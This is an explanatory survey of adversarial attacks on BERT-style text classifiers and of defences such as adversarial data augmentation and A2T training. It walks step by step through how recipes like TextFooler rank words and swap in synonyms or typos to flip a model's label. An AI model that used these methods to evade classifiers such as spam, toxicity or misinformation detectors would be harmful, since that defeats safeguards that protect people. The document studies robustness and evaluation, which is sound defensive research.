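# Adversarial training and data augmentation for language models, and the problem of anticipating attacks

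## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and attack recipes

A text classifier sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, toxic and harmless comments, or favourable and hostile film reviews. Many classifiers are language models adapted to this task. They often get more than 90% of ordinary test texts right, but an attacker can usually fool them by changing a few words without changing the meaning much. Adversarial data augmentation and adversarial training, the common defences, create such rewrites in advance, label them correctly and train the model on them. A companion technique, mixup, trains the model on blends of existing examples. It is harder to judge how much these methods help against rewrites that nobody anticipated during training, and the answer depends partly on how the attacks work.

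### How a language model becomes a classifier

Experiments in this field usually test BERT, a model Google released in 2018. It is old by now, though *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still describes transformers, the type of neural network BERT is, as strong baselines for text classification. BERT learned its general grasp of language in pretraining, by predicting hidden words in a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples. Many of the experiments use SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

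A review passes through the fine-tuned model in several steps. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front. Each token then gets a word embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the base version of BERT) that the model looks up in a table. Twelve layers follow, and each one recomputes every token's vector in the light of all the others, so that "cold" ends up with different vectors in "a cold drink" and "a cold, joyless film". The vectors that the layers produce are the model's hidden representations. The last layer's vector for the opening marker, h, serves as a summary of the whole text, and a small new layer turns it into probabilities:

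p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a table of weights with one row per category, b is a list of offsets, and softmax converts the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. Fine-tuning adjusts W, b and BERT's 110 million parameters to make −log p(y) small, where p(y) is the probability the model gives the correct label y.

A single number, the random seed, determines the initial values of W and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce classifiers with nearly equal accuracy that still disagree about particular texts. This disagreement undermines one way of testing defences.

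Attackers can also look for synonyms using embeddings, which map every word in a dictionary to its own vector (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*). Words that occur in similar contexts get nearby vectors, so a word's neighbours are candidate synonyms. Similar contexts do not guarantee similar meanings, however. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, found that in some embeddings the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better". Several attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which were adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push opposites apart. The attacker's embeddings do not have to be related to those inside the classifier.

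### Adversarial examples and recipes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model errs although a person would still give it the same label. Researchers usually write this as two conditions on an original text x with label y and an altered text x′:

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

The function f is the classifier, Sim is an automatic score of how similar two texts are, and ε is a threshold. A computer can check the first condition exactly, but the second only approximates human judgement and can be wrong. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who changes "she" to "he" to fool a model that identifies gender. The attack is invalid because the correct answer changes along with the model's answer.

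An attack recipe is a fully specified procedure for making adversarial examples. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, took the published attacks apart and found that each consists of four components:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. For classifiers the usual goal is "untargeted", which means that any wrong label will do.
- The transformation proposes edits, such as synonym swaps or typos.
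- The constraints throw out proposals that stray too far from the original.
- The search method decides which of the remaining edits to try and in what order. It cannot try every combination, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

The TextAttack software runs any of its attack recipes with one command. It had 16 recipes in 2020, and the August 2026 release lists 21, including one that inserts invisible characters into the text.

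### One review under attack

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a good attack recipe to follow step by step. In a demonstration by Morris and colleagues, a BERT classifier rated the five-word review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier rated the new review negative with 100% confidence. The walkthrough of this example below follows the real procedure, but its intermediate scores and rejected candidates are invented.

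The attacker has no access to the model's internals and can only submit texts and read off the scores, a situation that researchers call "black-box". TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It deletes each in turn and records how far the score of the correct label Y falls:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Suppose "performance by the actor" scores 0.55 for positive. The importance of "perfect" is then 0.99 − 0.55 = 0.44. If deleting "actor" leaves 0.97, its importance is 0.02. When a deletion flips the label by itself, the formula also adds the rise in the wrong label's score, which ranks that word higher. TextFooler then drops stop words such as "by" and "the", since changing them tends to break the grammar.

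TextFooler starts with "perfect" and collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, all with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way). Suppose these include "spotless", "flawless", "ideal" and "perfection". A part-of-speech check removes "perfection" because it is a noun. TextFooler then substitutes each remaining word into the sentence and uses a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the old and new sentences into vectors and compare them. It discards any candidate whose sentence falls below the sentence-similarity threshold.

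The classifier then scores the remaining candidates. If any candidate flips the label, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops, as it did with "spotless". If none had flipped the label, TextFooler would have kept the replacement that lowered the positive score most and moved on to the next word on its list. The attack fails if it runs out of words. For this review, the search could take at most 156 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and 50 for each of the three content words. Jin and colleagues counted 166 queries per review against BERT on a set of film reviews that average 20 words.

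On those reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. Much of that drop came from the ranking step, which selects the words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### How the well-known recipes differ

The experiments on defences repeatedly use six attack recipes. All six are untargeted, and their TextAttack versions may not change stop words or change the same word twice.

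| Recipe | Edit | Further constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Synonym from the WordNet thesaurus | None | Greedy, ranked by each word's importance and the effect of its synonyms |
| TextFooler | One of 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important word first |
| BAE | Word that BERT predicts for a blanked-out slot | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important word first |
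| PSO | Word with the same units of meaning in the HowNet database | Part of speech | Particle swarm |
| DeepWordBug | Typo: a letter swapped, replaced, dropped or added | Number of character edits | Greedy, most important word first |
| TextBugger | Typo, added space, look-alike character or one of 5 nearest words | Sentence similarity | Greedy, most important sentence first, then word |

"Greedy" means that the search settles one word at a time and never goes back. For PSO, Zang and colleagues instead keep a population of 60 rewrites, called "particles". Over up to 20 rounds, they move each particle towards its own best version so far and the best version found by the whole population, with occasional random changes. This explores more combinations but takes far more time. When Morris and colleagues reran the published attacks, some of the population-based ones needed over four days for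 1,000 long film reviews.

PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and PSO all replace whole words. DeepWordBug changes characters within words, for example turning "heart" into "herat", which a reader hardly notices. A model with a fixed vocabulary has no entry for "herat" and gives it the vector shared by all unknown words, so the meaning is lost. BERT splits the misspelling into smaller pieces, which is less drastic but still produces an unusual sequence. TextBugger can use either method, changing "foolish" to "fo0lish" or replacing it with "silly".

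Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) designed *BAE* because synonym lists ignore context. When they ran TextFooler on "This film offers many delights and surprises", they got "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". BAE uses BERT to fill in a blanked-out word, so the result usually reads better: "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". But a fluent replacement can still change the meaning. In "the food was good", BERT may well replace "good" with "bad", so BAE relies on a sentence-similarity check to reject such replacements.

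Adversarial rewrites do not always preserve the meaning of the original text. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) print a favourable review in which BAE changed "powerful" to "short", and another text in which "tears" became "greed". Annotators for Garg and Ramakrishnan identified the correct sentiment for 90% to 96% of original texts, depending on the dataset, but for only 79% to 83% of TextFooler's rewrites. Jin and colleagues had reported a better figure, 92% agreement between people's labels for originals and rewrites, on a sample of 100 film reviews. TextAttack's documentation cites a later analysis of two leading synonym attacks, in which 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. Tightening the constraints until the rewrites satisfied human judges cut the attacks' success by more than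 70 percentage points.

So a sizable share of what the literature counts as adversarial examples does not meet the definition. Some of the classifier's "errors" are reasonable answers to texts whose meaning has changed, and a defender who trains on those texts with their old labels teaches the model some mistakes. The weakness is still real, because many substitutions, such as "spotless" for "perfect", fool the classifier while preserving the meaning. But the reported attack success rates are probably too high.

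Researchers still use these recipes. *WADBERT* (2026) tested a detector of malicious web requests with TextFooler, BAE and three others, and the detector's accuracy under attack ranged from 63% to 84%. The paper adds that a high similarity score cannot guarantee that an altered request is still valid, let alone harmful.

### Three measures

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared many defences under the same conditions. It defines clean accuracy as the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly, and accuracy under attack as the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacker has tried to change the answer. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. An undefended BERT that sorted news articles by topic had a clean accuracy of 94.5%. The TextFooler attack reduced its accuracy to 19.1%, with a success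 rate of 79.6%.

Attackers normally skip texts that the model already gets wrong, so the success rate should be the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, (94.5 − 19.1) / 94.5, or about 79.8%. The small gap from the published figure may mean that the researchers measured clean accuracy on a larger set of texts than they attacked. *TextDecepter* (2020) instead defines "attack success rate" as the difference between the two accuracies, which would be 75.4 points here. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so that a poor classifier does not make the attack look strong.

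Numbers from different papers are also hard to compare because recipes with the same name can have different settings. Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy to 12.5% with TextFooler on the same news dataset, compared with 19.1% in the benchmark. The benchmark's version could change at most 30% of the words and had a limited number of queries, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

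Comparing one recipe with another is riskier still. In the reruns by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded in 94.8% of its attacks on BERT with SST-2, PSO in 91.3%, DeepWordBug in 81.3% and BAE in 66.6%. These rates don't rank the attacks on equal terms, because BAE had a stricter similarity constraint than TextFooler. BAE's sentences had to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with the original. TextFooler's threshold works out at about 0.88, and the software compared each new version only with the one just before it, so small changes could add up. The TextAttack documentation advises against comparing unmodified recipes.

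### Fixed test sets and fresh attacks

Static attack evaluation runs an attack recipe once against an ordinary, undefended model, saves the resulting texts and tests the defended model on them. Targeted attack evaluation runs the recipe again from scratch against each model under test. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, which introduced the defence AMDA, and showed with a simple experiment how much the choice of evaluation matters.

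They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, attacked it with PWWS and TextFooler, and kept the adversarial examples as fixed test sets. Then they fine-tuned BERT twice more without any defence, changing only the random seed. The table gives the percentage of test sentences that each model got right.

| Model | Clean | PWWS, fixed set | PWWS, fresh attack | TextFooler, fixed set | TextFooler, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
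| Original BERT | 92.04 | 19.17 | 19.17 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| New seed 1 | 91.10 | 44.98 | 18.73 | 45.36 | 3.46 |
| New seed 2 | 90.94 | 45.63 | 20.26 | 45.80 | 2.97 |

Changing only the seed raised accuracy on the fixed PWWS set from 19.17% to 44.98%, but the same model scored 18.73% under a fresh PWWS attack, slightly worse than the original. Fixed sets were more misleading on IMDB, a dataset of much longer film reviews, where one reseeded model scored 76.64% on the fixed TextFooler set and 1.64% under a fresh attack. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, showed the same pattern.

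A fixed set of adversarial examples makes new models look more robust than they are, because it is largely a list of the original model's mistakes. For each sentence, PWWS searched many rewrites for one that the original model got wrong. It succeeded on about 73 of every 100 sentences, cutting accuracy from 92.04% to 19.17%. The original model scores zero on those 73 by construction, so any other model can only do as well or better. A new model can do worse only on the 19 or so that the original still got right. A greedy attack also stops as soon as the label flips, which probably leaves many rewrites just past the boundary between positive and negative. Retraining moves that boundary a little, which puts some of them back on the correct side. The new model has different weaknesses, and only a new search will find them.

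Jin and colleagues had seen something similar between different kinds of model. They gave rewritten IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to two older types of neural network, which classified 84.1% and 85.1% of them correctly. Both networks were still vulnerable to TextFooler, which reduced their accuracy to below 1% when run against them directly.

Static evaluation measures how a model fares against an attacker who cannot query it and has to reuse texts made for another model. This is a realistic threat, since Li and colleagues, who built TextBugger, fooled several commercial online services with texts they had made against their own offline models. But static results need the right baseline. On the fixed PWWS set, changing the seed is enough to reach 45%, so a defence should be compared with that figure rather than with the undefended model's 19%. Published work has used both kinds of test,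 sometimes without making clear which, and Si and colleagues had to email some authors to find out.

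## How many rewrites an attacker can choose from, and what covering them means

A fresh attack usually finds new mistakes because even a short sentence has an enormous number of possible rewrites. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, give the count for synonym swaps. Suppose a text has N words and each word has M possible substitutes. At every position the attacker has M + 1 options, because the original word can also stay. The options multiply across positions, and one of the resulting combinations is the original text itself, so the number of rewrites is

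(M + 1)^N − 1

If each word in a 20-word sentence has 10 possible substitutes, the sentence has 11^20 − 1 rewrites, or about 6.7 × 10^20. Nearly three quarters of these change 18 words or more, and few readers would consider them the same sentence as the original.

Attack recipes therefore often limit the number of changes. To count the rewrites with exactly k changed words, choose the k positions, which can happen in C(20, k) ways, and then pick one of 10 substitutes at each. With at most six changes, the total is

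200 + 19,000 + 1,140,000 + 48,450,000 + 1,550,400,000 + 38,760,000,000 = 40,360,009,200

or about 4.0 × 10^10. Six words out of 20 is 30%, the limit that Li and colleagues set for news articles in their benchmark of defences. Other constraints shrink the space further, as the table shows for a sentence with eight stop words.

| What the attacker may do to the 20-word sentence | Rewrites |
|---|---|
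| Change any number of words, with 10 substitutes for each | 6.7 × 10^20 |
| Change at most 6 words, with 10 substitutes for each | 4.0 × 10^10 |
| The same, but leave the 8 stop words alone | 1.0 × 10^9 |
| The same, with 3 substitutes for each remaining word | 912,717 |
| The same, with 1 substitute for each remaining word | 2,509 |

A sentence-similarity filter removes still more rewrites, but the number depends on the sentence, so no formula gives it. Longer texts have more possible rewrites. The news articles in the benchmark average 44 words, and with 50 substitutes per word and 13 changes allowed, an article of that length has about 6 × 10^32 rewrites before the similarity filter.

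Under the six-word limit, a defender who adds one adversarial example per training sentence covers one in 40 billion possible rewrites. Generating the rest for one sentence would take more than 15 months at a thousand per second. Li and colleagues call adversarial data augmentation "extremely insufficient" for this reason. But an attacker doesn't try every rewrite either. The benchmark allows 2,200 queries for a 44-word article, and TextFooler needed only 317 on average against an undefended BERT.

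### Three senses of coverage

Coverage of texts is the share of permitted rewrites that appear in the training data. It is close to zero for any defence that works by listing examples.

Coverage can also mean how much of the region around a sentence's vectors in embedding space the training reaches. AMDA's claim to cover more of the search space uses the word in this sense, since mixup creates new points between existing examples. Most of these points don't correspond to any text, so a defender can train on many closely spaced points in a region without learning how many actual rewrites it contains.

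Covering attack families means training on different kinds of edit. Even a defender who trained on all 40 billion synonym rewrites would have no example of a typo like "herat". *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text, measured how much 36 attack methods differ in the edits they make. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns of edits, the average difference was 0.38 between methods and 0.07 within a single method. Thousands more examples from one method would therefore add little information about the edits another makes.

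### Why a model can be right about texts it never saw

A classifier is smooth if small changes to its input cause only small changes in its scores. Before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the correct label leads its nearest rival by some margin m. Suppose that no single swap, whatever the other words are, can reduce this lead by more than δ. After k swaps the lead is still at least m − kδ, so the label cannot change as long as

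kδ < m

With m = 4 and δ = 0.6, six swaps leave a lead of at least 0.4, so the model classifies all 40 billion rewrites correctly, even if it trained on none of them. With δ = 0.9, the guarantee covers only the 49.6 million rewrites with at most four swaps, or 0.12% of the total. The model may still classify many of the rest correctly.

An ordinary BERT is not this smooth, as the single swap of "spotless" for "perfect" showed. Training on a few rewrites can still help because rewrites reuse the same word swaps. The 20-word sentence has 6.7 × 10^20 rewrites, but they combine only 200 different single swaps, and the same substitutes appear in other sentences. A model that learns from one review that "spotless" is praise can apply that to other reviews.

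Many of these substitutes are rare in the model's training data. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) counted how often such words occur in the training data for Yelp, a set of customer reviews. The words that TextFooler replaced had a median of 4,240 occurrences, and the words it put in had a median of 19. Hauser and colleagues then trained BERT for 12 rounds, each time adding a copy of every review with important words swapped for randomly drawn neighbours. This gave the model about a dozen rewrites per review, none of them made by an attack, yet TextFooler's success rate fell from 90% to 30%. The same method lowered it less on news articles, from 85% to 52%.

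If training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, memorised answers cannot explain a model's good results, but the low coverage does not by itself prove that protection is poor.

### Which rewrites belong in the count

The formula counts every rewrite that a recipe permits, including those that change the correct answer and so are not adversarial examples. M should count only acceptable substitutes.

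In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took the words that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news articles and checked each word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings against the WordNet thesaurus. On average, 1.23 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms, and only 0.22 were synonyms in the sense used in the sentence. A 20-word sentence has 6.7 × 10^29 rewrites if M = 30, at most about 9 million if M averages 1.23, and at most 52 if M averages 0.22.

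PWWS takes its candidate replacements from WordNet regardless of which sense of a word is meant, so it may turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 PWWS swaps and found that 20% matched the right sense and 75% matched a wrong one.

WordNet is a strict test, though. It divides senses finely, software rather than people picked the sense of each word, and many good substitutes are not listed as synonyms. A substitute doesn't have to be a synonym to keep the label. Changing "film" to "documentary" in a rave review alters the meaning, but the review is still positive. The real number of label-preserving rewrites must be well above 52, but nobody has counted them.

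People's judgements also depend on whether they are asked about the meaning or the label. Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 swaps from each of four attacks, with a few surrounding words, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy had 378 adults label original and rewritten reviews as positive or negative. The table compares the four attacks that appear in both studies. BERT-Attack, like BAE, uses BERT to propose substitutes.

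| Attack | Swaps that preserve the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Rewrites that people give the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but give very different impressions of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants chose the official label for 88.8% of unaltered reviews. They chose it for 85.9% of reviews altered by TextFooler, barely a decline, and for 55.4% of those altered by BAE, which is close to chance. The average across all nine attacks tested was 71.9%. Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks are invalid. They counted an attack as valid only if every swap preserved the meaning, and treated the swaps as independent. If 24% of single swaps pass, only about 6% of pairs do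 (0.24 × 0.24). Requiring every swap to preserve the meaning is reasonable for an attacker who must go unnoticed, but it is much stricter than the definition of an adversarial example, which concerns only the label.

Stricter filters can keep out more of the rewrites that change a text's meaning, but they also make an attack succeed less often. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers rate on a five-point scale whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28, where 4 means "agree". They then raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and added a grammar checker. On short film reviews, the average rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The word threshold accounted for most of that drop, since the success rate was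 52.9% without it. Hauser and colleagues object that such thresholds also discard many swaps that their own raters had accepted.

Sentence similarity is a weak filter. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their opposites, the similarity score fell only slightly, about as much as when they used synonyms. Word similarity in counter-fitted embeddings separated opposites from true synonyms almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance at spotting synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

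Newer results vary just as widely. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to fool misinformation detectors. Raters found that 318 of 680 entries kept the original meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense, according to the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*. One team's paper, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), reports that only 11% of its examples kept the meaning, and cites one in which a "professional athlete" became a "professional maid". A swap like that might not affect the tone of a film review, but it changes a factual claim. *LBA* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to judge several recent attacks, and the consistency scores were 61% to 66% for film reviews and mostly 76% to 82% for news.

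Some studies are more favourable to the attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022), raters judged that a synonym swap had left the correct answer unchanged 82% of the time. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) points out that such tests have no standard settings, and that results depend on the instructions, the raters and the dataset. Morris and colleagues found that the wording of the question also matters, because people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

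Nearly all these figures also describe successful attacks rather than the whole search space. An attack keeps the rewrites that change the model's answer, and a rewrite that changes the correct answer is more likely to be one of them. In a rare comparison, *Double Perturbation* (2021) found that 85% of ordinary examples kept their meaning after a synonym swap, compared with 71% of examples that a search had picked out as vulnerable. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that only about 10% of generated examples won at least four of five votes for the original label. Selection may explain part of this very low figure, because the procedure favoured examples that fooled several models at once.

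### What mislabelled rewrites do in training

When a defender copies the original label onto each rewrite, the number of wrong labels this adds depends on the attack that produced the rewrites. Based on Dyrmishi and colleagues' figures, and allowing for the errors people make on unaltered reviews, TextFooler would add about 3 wrong labels per 100 rewrites and BAE about 33.

The clearest evidence of harm from wrong labels comes from images. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained a classifier on altered images with labels copied from the originals. Its test error fell, then rose as it fitted the wrong labels. Random noise, which doesn't change what an image shows, had no such effect. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that a classifier of simple digit images became easier to attack as the share of wrong labels in its training data grew.

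The evidence for text is thinner. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a training set of 9,595 film reviews, and BERT's clean accuracy fell slightly. With 825 examples from the stricter version of the attack, it rose slightly. Neither set made the model measurably more robust. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that clean accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 points after training on its adversarial examples, and infers that most of their labels were still right. That inference is weak, because clean accuracy can stay almost the same even when many training examples are bad. Hauser and colleagues' random swaps included many bad substitutes, yet clean accuracy on Yelp fell only from 97.3% to 97.1%.

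Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for a different kind of damage. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, repeatedly swapping random synonyms into the training sentences. Synonym attacks on the model then succeeded 10.6% of the time, down from 36.6%. But when they replaced a word with its opposite, so that the correct answer should change, the model wrongly kept its old answer in 63.3% of cases, up from 57.5%. It had become less sensitive to changes of wording in general, including those that change the correct answer. A2T, Yoo and Qi's training method, also checks part of speech and sentence similarity before it accepts a swap. It caused no such increase, but it gave less protection, with synonym attacks still succeeding 21.7% of the time. Covering more of the region around a sentence therefore helps only if the correct answer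 stays the same throughout that region.

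## Training on synonym-swapped examples

Defenders who train on synonym swaps must decide when to make them. In adversarial data augmentation (ADA), they make the whole batch once, before the final training run:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on the ordinary training set.
2. Run an attack recipe against it on the training texts, and keep every rewrite that fools it, with the original text's label.
3. Add these rewrites to the training set and train a classifier on the enlarged set.

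In adversarial training, the attack runs repeatedly as the model learns, so each new batch of examples exploits the model's current weaknesses.

ADA needs only one round of attacks, so it is practical even with slow recipes, and researchers still use it. *destroR* (2025), for example, adds attack examples to the training data of five models that classify Bangla texts. But the examples are built from one particular model's mistakes. In Si and colleagues' experiment, an undefended BERT trained with a new random seed correctly classified at least 26 of every 73 PWWS examples that had fooled the original. If the same holds for training texts, at least a third of the examples in an ADA batch are not adversarial for the model that trains on them. Morris and colleagues also used ADA when they trained BERT on TextFooler examples, which left it no harder to fool.

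### The min-max objective

Adversarial training comes from work on images, where researchers state its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, S(x) is the search space of the text x, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the training set. L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log p(y). The inner maximum selects the rewrite with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. A model that reached a low value of this objective would do well on every permitted rewrite of most training texts, including rewrites not used in training.

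For images, a computer can approximate the inner maximum quickly by nudging every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. Words can't be nudged this way, since nothing lies halfway between "perfect" and "spotless". *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) explains that finding the inner maximum therefore takes a lot of computation for text. Defenders cannot check billions of rewrites per sentence, so they use an attack recipe to find one rewrite that the model gets wrong, often only narrowly, rather than the worst one.

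In practice, defenders also want the model to stay accurate on unaltered texts, so they minimise a sum:

L(x) + αL(x_adv)

The weight α sets how much the adversarial example x_adv counts. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a review and 0.02 on its adversarial rewrite. The losses are 0.01 and 3.91, so with α = 1 the rewrite accounts for nearly all of the change to the parameters. Yoo and Qi tried only α = 1.

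### How A2T works

Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", to make this affordable for models like BERT. TextFooler's sentence encoder alone can take up 9 gigabytes of a graphics card's memory, which leaves too little room to train BERT on the same card. A2T therefore alternates between attacking and training:

1. Train on the unaltered texts for one epoch, which is one pass through the training set.
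2. Shuffle the training set and attack one text after another, skipping those on which the attack fails, until the adversarial examples number 20% of the training set.
3. Train for one epoch on all the unaltered texts plus the new examples.
4. Discard the examples and repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, each time attacking the model as it now stands.

For the IMDB film review dataset, which has 20,000 training texts, this means at most 4,000 new examples per adversarial epoch, or one in six of the texts the model trains on in that epoch.

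The attack itself follows TextFooler's outline with cheaper parts. TextFooler's ranking by deletion takes 300 runs of the model for a 300-word review. A2T ranks them by the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each number in a word's embedding, how fast the loss would change if that number changed:

I(w) = sum of the absolute values of the gradient of L with respect to w's embedding

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this score for every word. A2T then works down the list. It takes candidate replacements for each word from its nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, which Yoo and Qi computed in advance, and rejects any that are a different part of speech. To check that the new sentence still resembles the old one, A2T uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder.

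A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack a BERT classifier on 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268. Replacing only TextFooler's ranking step with a gradient-based one cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so that change accounts for about three quarters of the saving.

Before A2T, *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) had already built a fast attack, using gradients to choose synonym swaps for training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applied the same idea to character edits, to protect the text half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Its attack took 1.8 to 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for an older attack, and training with either gave similar accuracy under attack. A defender apparently doesn't need the strongest available attack to train a fairly robust model.

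### What A2T achieved

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets and ran new attacks on each trained model using 1,000 test texts. Two of the datasets, IMDB and Yelp, contain long reviews. Movie Reviews consists of single sentences, with only 8,500 for training, and SNLI consists of sentence pairs for which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT, first after ordinary training and then after A2T training. A2T-MLM is a variant of A2T's attack that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions.

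| Attack | IMDB | Movie Reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
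| A2T-MLM | 76.6% → 61.7% | 37.7% → 33.2% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 77.9% → 76.7% |

A2T training works well against A2T's own attack on all four datasets. Its gains against the four published attacks are large on IMDB and mostly small on the other datasets. It lowered the published attacks' success rates in 30 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, but more than half of those drops were under six percentage points. After A2T training, BERT correctly classifies about 32% of IMDB reviews under TextFooler, roughly twice as many as before, compared with about 8% on Movie Reviews.

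The weak result for TextFooler probably reflects the strict constraints that Yoo and Qi gave A2T to keep the quality of its rewrites high. The two attacks choose words and substitutes in much the same way, but on Movie Reviews A2T fooled an undefended BERT only 20.9% of the time, against 91.6% for TextFooler. TextFooler evidently finds many effective rewrites that A2T never produces, and training on A2T's rewrites did little to defend against them. The success against PSO on IMDB is harder to explain, since PSO differs from A2T in both its source of substitutes and its search.

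Yoo and Qi also ran a static test of the A2T-trained model, using 1,000 TextFooler rewrites of IMDB reviews that had fooled an ordinary BERT. The model classified 94.0% of them correctly, but a fresh TextFooler attack on the same model succeeded 66.0% of the time. On a similar fixed set, Si and colleagues' undefended BERT scored 76.64% after only a change of seed, so A2T accounts for only part of the 94.0%.

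Training with A2T barely changed clean accuracy, which rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the three review datasets for both models (from 93.97% to 94.49% for BERT on IMDB, for example) and fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi also tested each model on a dataset from another source, such as Yelp reviews for a model trained on IMDB. Accuracy on these datasets rose in six of eight cases, though it fell by two points for the BERT model trained on Movie Reviews.

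A2T training moved BERT's summary vector for an adversarial example closer to its vector for the original, which is roughly the aim of the min-max objective. It also made BERT's answers somewhat easier to explain. When Yoo and Qi deleted the words that LIME, an explanation tool, had marked as most important, the A2T-trained model's confidence on IMDB fell further than the ordinary model's. The difference was negligible for RoBERTa.

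### Substitutes from a masked language model

To see how much the choice of substitutes matters, Yoo and Qi also trained models on A2T-MLM, which gets its substitutes from a masked language model (MLM), which predicts hidden words. This training cut A2T-MLM's success rate against BERT from 76.6% to 48.3% on IMDB and from 77.9% to 37.1% on SNLI. It also helped more against BAE than training on A2T did in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, presumably because BAE gets its substitutes from such a model too.

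But clean accuracy fell in all eight combinations, by as much as three points for RoBERTa on SNLI. TextFooler's success against BERT on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%, so the defended model was easier to fool than the undefended one. RoBERTa did better with the variant. On IMDB, A2T-MLM training reduced TextFooler's success against it from 95.2% to 72.9%, compared with 82.4% after A2T training.

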